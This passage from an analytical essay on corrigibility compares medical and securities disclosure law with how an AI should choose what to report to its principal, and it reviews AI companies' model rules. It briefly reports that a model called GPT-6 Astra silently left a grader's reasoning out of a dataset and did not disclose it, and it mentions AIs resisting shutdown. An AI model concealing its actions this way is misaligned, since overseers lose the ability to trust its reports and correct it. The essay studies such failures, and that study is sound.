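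Six models, most of them small, answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which always saw the facts, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with all of them. On a sample of 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of human judges at 0.92. Part of the improvement follows from scoring the answers on fit, because a model can hardly fit its answer to a situation it knows nothing about.

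In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in stronger models. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance without saying who the user was. Health and finance professionals had invented users who were more or less vulnerable because of factors such as illness, isolation or debt. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the invented ones.

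The same answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user, 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable users, and only 3 (somewhat unsafe) for the most vulnerable. The models seem to have given advice suited to someone who is doing reasonably well. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could get safer advice by describing themselves. They asked regular users of language models which facts they would be likely to mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups largely picked the same ones. But adding five of these facts to the question raised the score for the most vulnerable users only from 3 to almost 4. Five facts may not be enough, or it may be harder to give safe advice to someone who is ill, isolated and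 in debt. The researchers didn't test what the models would do with the whole profile.

The models in these two studies lacked information about the user, rather than failing to notice, rank or mention information they had. They couldn't have inferred from general knowledge about people that this particular user had lost his job. A reporting filter could face the same problem, because a warning that most managers could ignore, such as a faint smell of solvent, may be urgent for one with severe asthma.

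But the missing information was mostly about circumstances, not values. None of the ten facts in Wu and colleagues' list describes what the user cares about. People with and without a history of self-harm would usually both want advice that doesn't put them in danger, but different advice is dangerous for each group. A general model of human concerns, combined with some facts about the principal's situation, could handle cases like these. The AI would have to learn about the manager's asthma, but the general model would already cover her wish to breathe easily.

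This makes the results less damaging to the defender of CAST than they first appear. It also means the studies don't measure the difference between Ines and Karl, two owners who could have the same age, income and health and still disagree about what the letters are worth. The studies can't show how often people differ in this way, or how much harm an AI does by assuming they don't.

Wu and colleagues also tested how few questions an AI could ask and still get the information it needed. Some facts helped much more than others, and emotional state and mental health were among the most useful. But the best three facts to ask for varied from one scenario to the next, so the researchers built an agent that chooses which facts to ask for and stops when it judges it has enough. It asked an average of 2.7 questions, and the average score rose from 2.86 to 3.77. A manager could easily answer three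 questions like these. However, the agent chose from the researchers' own list of ten facts, and such a list wouldn't have included old letters.

### Whether learning from human text is value learning

Even if future models pass all these tests, a critic of CAST could object that they did so by learning our values, which corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

The defender can answer that a model gains this knowledge as it learns about the world. A model that learns to predict human writing has to learn that patients complain about low moods and hardly ever about their thyroid-stimulating hormone, just as it has to learn that water boils. Nobody has to write down a theory of value or study the principal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a related point in an essay on whether AIs will be too alien to be safe. He argues that natural selection couldn't have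 made people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history people had no concept of doing so. Language models, by contrast, need to understand concepts like honesty and harmlessness very early in training, before developers begin to shape their behavior.

The critic can reply that this is still value learning. The model has inferred what people care about from their complaints, advice columns and accident reports, and like any learner it can make mistakes, whether or not we call the result "knowledge of the world".

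The critic is right that this is value learning, and a language model has done a great deal of it before it starts working for its principal. But this weakens the case for CAST very little, because the AI can know human values without adopting them as its goals. It would be a problem only if the knowledge were wrong in ways the principal couldn't discover.

Carlsmith also thinks that human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motivations if the model has them early. He finds this reassuring because he worries about AIs with strange goals. But it is less convenient for CAST, and Harms would have reason to worry that such a model might come to care about some human concerns for their own sake. GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about safety research may be an example.

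The critic's other objection is that concepts learned from text may fail in unfamiliar cases. Some experiments support this. The open-weight models in Sun and colleagues' test lost most of their ability when the wording changed but the danger stayed the same. Carlsmith, however, thinks the good behaviour that developers train into models has carried over fairly well to new situations. He argues that anyone who treats a model's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also consider the many cases where nothing strange happens.

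Carlsmith also argues that an AI's concepts don't have to match ours exactly. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility. He reads the book as arguing that current training methods will give AIs alien drives, which would be catastrophic in a powerful AI. He accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that pursued them as hard as it could over the long term. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and that these can tolerate more error. He compares them to programs that classify pictures, which can make mistakes no person would, for instance on an image designed to fool them, and still be reliable enough to use. Such a program only has to be right in enough of the cases it meets, including some that differ from its training.

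Carlsmith is mainly concerned with whether an AI will refuse chances to go rogue, such as a chance to resist shutdown. Choosing what to report probably requires more human-like concepts than refusing those chances does. An AI can refuse to disable its off switch for a reason that no person would recognise, and the switch will still work. But if the plant's AI has a slightly odd idea of what counts as harm, it could choose a different five messages out of a million readings, and the manager wouldn't know what she had missed. Carlsmith notes that an AI's behaviour in a new situation is harder to predict if its motivations are alien, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations in an AI smarter than we are.

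However, many unfamiliar cases involve a new cause of a familiar harm. If a new process at the plant produces a gas nobody has made before, the AI can use chemistry to predict that the gas will damage people's lungs, and it already knows they would mind. General knowledge of human concerns should work well here, provided the AI notices the gas.

Relying on a model's knowledge of what people want to be warned about is less likely to work when people haven't settled whether they care. Arbital's frozen brain was once such a case, but a current language model would probably recognise it because people have since written a good deal about freezing brains. Later cases will be ones nobody has written about. A test like PaSBench can't include them, since its scenarios come from safety handbooks and its annotators removed anything controversial. The AI could ask its principal whether she cares about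 something new, but only if it already suspected that a person might care.

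## Disclosure rules in medicine, finance and AI companies

Human advisers face a version of the plant AI's problem. A surgeon can't describe everything that might go wrong in an operation, and a company can't tell its shareholders everything that happened last year. When an adviser omits something that turns out to matter, a court may have to decide whether the omission was acceptable. The rules courts have developed are useful evidence of how much advisers need to know about the people they advise.

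### What doctors have to tell patients

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and sometimes the shoulders get stuck after the head comes out. Doctors call this shoulder dystocia and treat it as a major emergency. The risk for a diabetic mother was 9–10%, but Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention it.

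The baby's shoulders did get stuck. McLellan took 12 minutes to free him, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean section would have prevented the injury.

McLellan had thought the risk of serious injury was too small to mention. When a diabetic mother's baby gets stuck, the chance of nerve damage in its arm is about 0.2%, and the chance that a trapped umbilical cord will cause cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size but hadn't asked about specific risks. McLellan said she would have explained them if asked.

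The Scottish courts found in favour of the health board. They mainly considered whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted McLellan's silence as proper, and some of the expert witnesses did accept it. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2015. Lords Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, wrote that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any *material* risk in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if either of these conditions holds:

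- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

The reasonable-person condition works much like a general model of human concerns combined with some facts about the patient's situation. The particular-patient condition covers people with unusual reasons to care about a risk. Kerr and Reed took it from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye risked going blind in the other. The table applies both conditions to the chemical plant.

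| What the AI observes | Would a reasonable person in charge think it significant? | What could show that this person would |
|---|---|---|
| A relief valve that may have stuck | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| A faint, legal smell of solvent in the street | Perhaps | She has asthma, or has promised the neighbours clean air |
| A pump that draws 2% more electricity | Probably not | She has asked about the electricity bill |
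| The overwritten family archive | Perhaps | Karl has talked about his grandmother's letters |
| 41 pigeons on the roof | No | She breeds racing pigeons |

A doctor only has to act on what they know or should know about the patient. Kerr and Reed didn't require doctors to investigate each patient's outlook on life before mentioning a risk. If Karl has talked about the letters, the AI should know that he would want to hear about the archive. If he never has, the AI might meet the legal standard by saying nothing, and he would still lose the letters. Negligence law determines who is to blame for an omission, but CAST relies on the principal finding out about the AI's mistakes, so a filter that would satisfy a court may not be good enough for CAST.

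Lady Hale, who agreed with Kerr and Reed, explained that one woman may care so much about giving birth naturally that she accepts the risks to herself and her baby, while another may give up natural birth to avoid them. Both women need to know about shoulder dystocia to choose, so McLellan didn't have to work out which kind of patient she had before mentioning it. Deciding what to tell someone can take much less knowledge of their values than deciding for them.

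### Patients who don't know what to ask

Under the older rule, a doctor had to answer truthfully and fully if a patient asked about specific risks, but often didn't have to mention them otherwise. Harms's obedient AI follows much the same rule, since it would admit to being misaligned if its developers thought to ask.

Kerr and Reed thought this rule "profoundly unsatisfactory". The more a patient already knows, the more easily she can ask the right question, so patients who know little get the least information under the rule. They can only say that they are worried, as Montgomery did. Many patients also feel too intimidated to question a doctor. The plant's manager may not find her AI intimidating, but she would also have difficulty asking about risks she has never heard of.

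The courts also disagreed about which risk to consider. The Scottish judges focused on the small chance of a grave injury to the baby, while Kerr and Reed focused on the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, which is frightening and dangerous for the mother whether or not it injures the baby. It leads to heavy bleeding after the birth in about 11% of cases and to the most severe kind of tear in 3.8%. An AI that used a 1% threshold for reporting risks would mention shoulder dystocia but leave out cerebral palsy, even though many parents would want to know about shoulder dystocia because of the risk of cerebral palsy.

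Kerr and Reed concluded that a percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material. Materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the treatment's benefits matter to her, and what alternatives she has. They cited an earlier case about a risk of around 1% that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage in the child. The judge in that case had observed that such a risk may seem insubstantial to a doctor but very substantial to a mother.

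McLellan used a numerical threshold to decide when to offer a caesarean section. For most diabetic mothers it was an expected birth weight of 4.5 kilograms, but she lowered it to 4 kilograms for Montgomery because Montgomery was so short. She estimated that the baby would weigh 3.9 kilograms at 38 weeks, but she had arranged to induce labour five days later. She accepted in court that an estimate for that date would have been over 4 kilograms, and the baby weighed 4.25 kilograms at birth. She had also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant operating on virtually all her diabetic patients.

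Correction-relevance is meant to reveal mistakes like this one, which didn't depend on anyone's values. Montgomery couldn't correct it because she didn't know there was a threshold or how close she was to it. If the plant's AI also uses thresholds, the manager would benefit from hearing about near misses, although reporting them would use some of her five messages.

### An adviser who knew what her patients wanted

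McLellan accurately predicted what mattered to Montgomery. She told the court that if she had raised the risk, Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean section, as any diabetic patient would. She gave this as a reason for not discussing the risk with her patients, because she thought caesarean sections weren't in mothers' interests.

McLellan therefore had the information about values that a good reporting filter needs, and better information about them wouldn't have changed what she said. She seems to have meant well, and her mistake resembles that of an AI that doesn't tell Alice about her leftover grocery money for Alice's own good. This supports Harms's view that an AI should aim to leave decisions with its principal, because an adviser who aims to do what is good for someone may withhold what that person most wants to know.

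To follow Kerr and Reed's rule, a doctor needs some idea of her patient's priorities, but she doesn't have to adopt them and may even find them baffling. McLellan could still believe that a vaginal birth was better, recommend one, and explain why, as long as she made sure that Montgomery knew enough to disagree.

The rule has exceptions. Doctors needn't discuss risks with patients who make clear they don't want to, and doctors can withhold a risk if they reasonably believe disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. Cora uses a similar exception when she hesitates to give Prince the evidence against his religion. Kerr and Reed warned that doctors must not use the health exception to stop patients from making choices the doctors think are wrong.

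Kerr and Reed also considered the attention limit. They said a doctor doesn't do her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient can't be expected to understand, or by routinely getting the patient to sign a form. Critics of the rule could say that a normal appointment is too short for the required discussion, and that doctors afraid of lawsuits will become defensive. Kerr and Reed replied that the law has to make even hurried doctors stop and talk. This is reasonable for an operation with a handful of serious risks, but it doesn't help much with a million readings a day.

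### Which options to mention

Eight years later, in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled how doctors should choose which alternative treatments to discuss. A man went into hospital twice with chest pains and saw the same cardiologist both times. She neither prescribed nor discussed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen because, in her professional judgement, they weren't appropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have told him about the drugs.

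Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board [2023] UKSC 26* (2023), a summary by a group of barristers, describes a dispute over whether doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, using their professional skill, or whether the answer depends on the "circumstances, objectives and values" of the individual patient. The court left the decision to doctors. An alternative isn't reasonable if the doctor rejects it and a responsible body of medical opinion would support her.

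In the judges' example, a condition has ten possible treatments and a doctor properly concludes that only four are reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, including the ones she doesn't recommend, and about the material risks of each, but she doesn't have to mention the other six.

The plant's AI could work the same way. It could use its knowledge of engineering to rule out most ways to deal with a stuck valve, then use its knowledge of people to decide which features of the remaining ones to mention. This limits how much it has to know about the manager, because many options are bad whatever she values. For example, an option that costs more, takes longer and is more likely to start a fire isn't worth her time unless it has some advantage she might care about.

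However, a patient never hears about a treatment that the doctor wrongly ruled out. Other doctors can check that decision by testifying that no responsible doctor would have rejected the treatment. Engineers could check an AI's judgement in the same way if it knew about as much as they did. If the AI understood valves much better than any engineer, people would find it hard to tell an expert judgement from a mistake.

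### What companies have to tell shareholders

American courts also use the word "material" for facts that a company mustn't leave out when it asks its shareholders to vote. The definition comes from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to acquire the rest by giving TSC's shareholders a mixture of National's securities. The deal went through, but the day before the shareholders met to vote on it, one of them sued because the document recommending it had omitted several facts.

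A lower court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this covered too much, because managers afraid of being sued could bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information", which would leave them less able to make a good decision. The court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

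The change from "might" to "would" matters a great deal for a reporting filter. A reasonable plant manager might care about the pigeons, since their droppings could block a gutter, and she might care about almost any of the million readings for a similar reason. To cut the list to five, the AI needs some idea of how likely she is to care, and how much.

One of the omitted facts was an investment bank's valuation of the warrants, which gave their holders the right to buy National shares at a fixed price. The bank had supported the deal partly because it offered TSC's shareholders a substantial premium over the market price. The document listed the warrants' market price as $5.25 but didn't mention that the bank had valued them at about $3.50. The premium on TSC's common stock was 22% at the listed prices, but only 2% with the bank's value for the warrants. The companies replied that the premium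 was 14% even with the bank's value if you used the share prices from the day they set the terms. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding who was right, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the omission was material.

The court also ruled that an omitted fact is material only if it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The document didn't disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board, but shareholders already knew that National had some influence because the document did disclose that it owned 34% of TSC and had nominated half of its directors. As in Howard's example of the bidding company, the value of a fact depends on what else the person knows. An AI that has just told the manager about a fire in the control room doesn't need to send her another message saying that the room is unusually warm.

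### Events that may never happen

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered facts about uncertain events. In 1977 and 1978, the company Basic made three public statements denying that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. It then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime complained that the denials had cost them money.

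Basic wanted a rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The court rejected this, partly because a rule that is easy for managers to follow can still leave out information investors want. It also rejected the argument that early news of a possible merger would only mislead people, quoting another court's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Instead, it endorsed weighing the probability of an event against its magnitude. A takeover ends a small company's independence, so talks about one can be material even when they will probably fail.

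This is close to the calculation for Ines and Karl, in which the AI multiplied the probability of each fault by the loss. The British medical guidance that Kerr and Reed cited is a rougher version, under which doctors should mention serious harms even if they are very unlikely, and less serious ones if they are common. All of these rules require an estimate of how bad the event would be, and the AI needs value information to make that estimate.

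What matters to shareholders is easier to estimate than what matters to most people. To judge how much a possible merger would matter to them, the Supreme Court suggested looking at the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. These figures help because investors mostly share one concern, making money, which they can measure in dollars. A company that knew its shareholders only as investors could still choose fairly well what to tell them, but it would do much worse at choosing which of their family papers to save from a fire.

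This may be why American law has no condition about the particular shareholder like the one about the particular patient in *Montgomery*. The court in *TSC* called materiality an objective question about a reasonable investor. A company also sends the same document to thousands of people, so it couldn't tailor the contents to each of them. The plant's AI is in the doctor's position because it reports to one manager and can learn from her reactions.

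Finance is also a poor model for an AI that should report without being asked, because a company doesn't have to announce every material fact. The court in *Basic* considered whether the company's statements were accurate and complete, and treated the timing of disclosure about merger talks as a separate question of duty. Basic could have avoided misleading denials by saying "no comment". A corrigible AI that said "no comment" about its own faults would be honest, but its principal couldn't correct them.

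### Warnings that doctors dismiss

The judges in *TSC* and *Montgomery* assumed that too much information makes decisions worse. Some evidence on this comes from hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on these warnings and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings.

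Many of these overrides may have been justified. A doctor who has deliberately combined two drugs and is monitoring the patient doesn't need a warning that the drugs interact. We also can't tell from the override rate alone how much harm the extra warnings did. If doctors dismissed 96% of warnings without reading them, they would miss about 96% of the important ones. But the rate could be just as high if they read every warning and rejected only the irrelevant ones, in which case the harm would be the time they spent reading.

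Either way, the software's general knowledge about drugs wasn't enough to make most of its warnings worth acting on in the hospitals with the highest rates. It lacked information unrelated to values, such as whether the patient had taken both drugs safely for years or whether the doctor already knew of the interaction. A manager who ignored 96% of her AI's messages might likewise want it to learn more about the plant, or about what she already knew, before it learned more about her values.

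### The common sense behind the rules

None of these legal rules lists what matters to people. The court in *TSC* thought that judging materiality required "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would conclude from the facts, and that whoever decides the facts at trial, often a jury, should usually make them. It compared this to negligence cases, where courts regard juries as uniquely competent to say what a reasonable person would do.

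Jurors can do this because they have owned things, lost money and had bad news from doctors. McLellan didn't need a medical textbook to know that mothers would want to avoid an emergency in which a doctor might have to push the baby back into the womb. The reasonable-person condition looks short because doctors, judges and jurors already know most of what it refers to. Nobody has ever had to apply the condition without that knowledge, so we can't tell from its use how much of it an AI would need. Arbel's experiments suggest that language models have picked up a good part of it, though the models were less accurate about how much things matter.

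Even people with this knowledge apply the rules differently. Four Scottish judges found that McLellan had no duty to mention shoulder dystocia, while the seven judges of the UK Supreme Court had no doubt that she did. They disagreed partly because they used different legal tests. In *TSC*, the lower court thought several omissions were so obviously important that no trial was needed, but the US Supreme Court thought reasonable people could differ about all of them.

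Nearly all doctors also share some of their patients' main goals, such as living and avoiding pain, regardless of what the law requires. A rule that works for doctors might not work for an adviser that knew about those goals but didn't share them, such as a purely corrigible AI. Company managers are a slightly better comparison. They may want shareholders to approve a deal that is bad for the shareholders, and they disclose its faults because they would otherwise be liable. This suggests that an adviser can report well without wanting what the recipient wants, if it has another strong reason to report. Under CAST, corrigibility would have to be that reason. But managers still rely on an ordinary human understanding of what worries investors, and the threat of a lawsuit might not motivate a powerful AI.

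Courts also mostly hear about omissions that ended badly. If McLellan had said nothing about shoulder dystocia to 100 diabetic patients, around 90 of them would have given birth without it and had no reason to discover what she had left out. The law can still improve, because thousands of doctors treat millions of patients and somebody eventually sues, but a principal with one powerful AI may not get a second case to learn from.

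### What AI companies tell their models to report

AI companies now write reporting rules for the models themselves to follow. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should report any rogue behaviour it knows of, by itself or by another AI, to the relevant principals even if they haven't asked. Its principals are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. Claude should share other relevant information by default, but may leave it out if it isn't useful enough, if sharing it would endanger other people, or if the business has a legitimate reason to keep it back.

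The rule about rogue behaviour is close to correction-relevance, and the rule about other information relies on Claude's sense of what people want to know. Anthropic evidently thought neither was enough alone. Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, so its approach isn't CAST. But a CAST developer could use both rules, since neither requires the model to pursue the user's goals.

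OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the late 2025 versions, OpenAI counts it as deception to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This test resembles the "total mix" standard in *TSC*. OpenAI also wants a model that acts on someone's behalf to communicate clearly about possible side effects, especially costly or irreversible ones. To do this, the model has to recognise which side effects are important, and "important side effect" was Arbital's first example of a value-laden category.

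Writing a rule down doesn't ensure a model follows it. OpenAI published these standards well before GPT-6 Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of a dataset and decided not to mention it. Like McLellan, Astra had the relevant information about what the other person wanted.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) puts more weight on human control than on the model's own values. Microsoft published the code as a draft in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company hasn't yet trained any models on it. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, they must also fail a task rather than break the code, and they may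 not hide their reasoning from the people who review them.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news article, adds that the models must keep their reasoning and their messages to other AIs simple enough for people to understand, so that researchers or automated systems can monitor them. Like Cora's journal, this helps somebody who is already looking for faults, but it doesn't make the model report them. The rule about failing tasks also works well only if the model admits it has failed, which Astra didn't do.

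Microsoft is building tests to go with the code. The initial set covers 15 behaviours, including transparency and support for human autonomy, and breaks each into smaller features that a grader can score. One scenario checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer leaves the completed part alone instead of undoing it without being asked. Others check whether the model avoids false reassurance. These come closest to testing a reporting filter, because an AI that tells the plant's manager everything is fine has implicitly judged that none of its million readings would worry her.

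Scoring such an answer also requires knowledge of what would worry her. Microsoft used its own model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce the example conversations, so some of this knowledge presumably came from what that model had learned about people. Microsoft acknowledges that the 15 behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing. It has also asked the public whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test. Even developers who put human control first have needed a standard for what is good for people, at least to grade their models.

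The code also ranks Microsoft's own rules above the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), and those policies above the user's instructions. A doctor usually advises one patient, but the plant's AI might have Karl as its operator and the manager as its user. Suppose Karl has told the AI not to discuss emissions with his staff, and the manager has asked to hear about anything that could affect the neighbours. Karl's policy would normally take priority, so the AI wouldn't tell her about the smell of solvent, however well it understood her concerns. Under CAST the AI has a single principal, but somebody still has to decide whether that is Karl, the manager or both.
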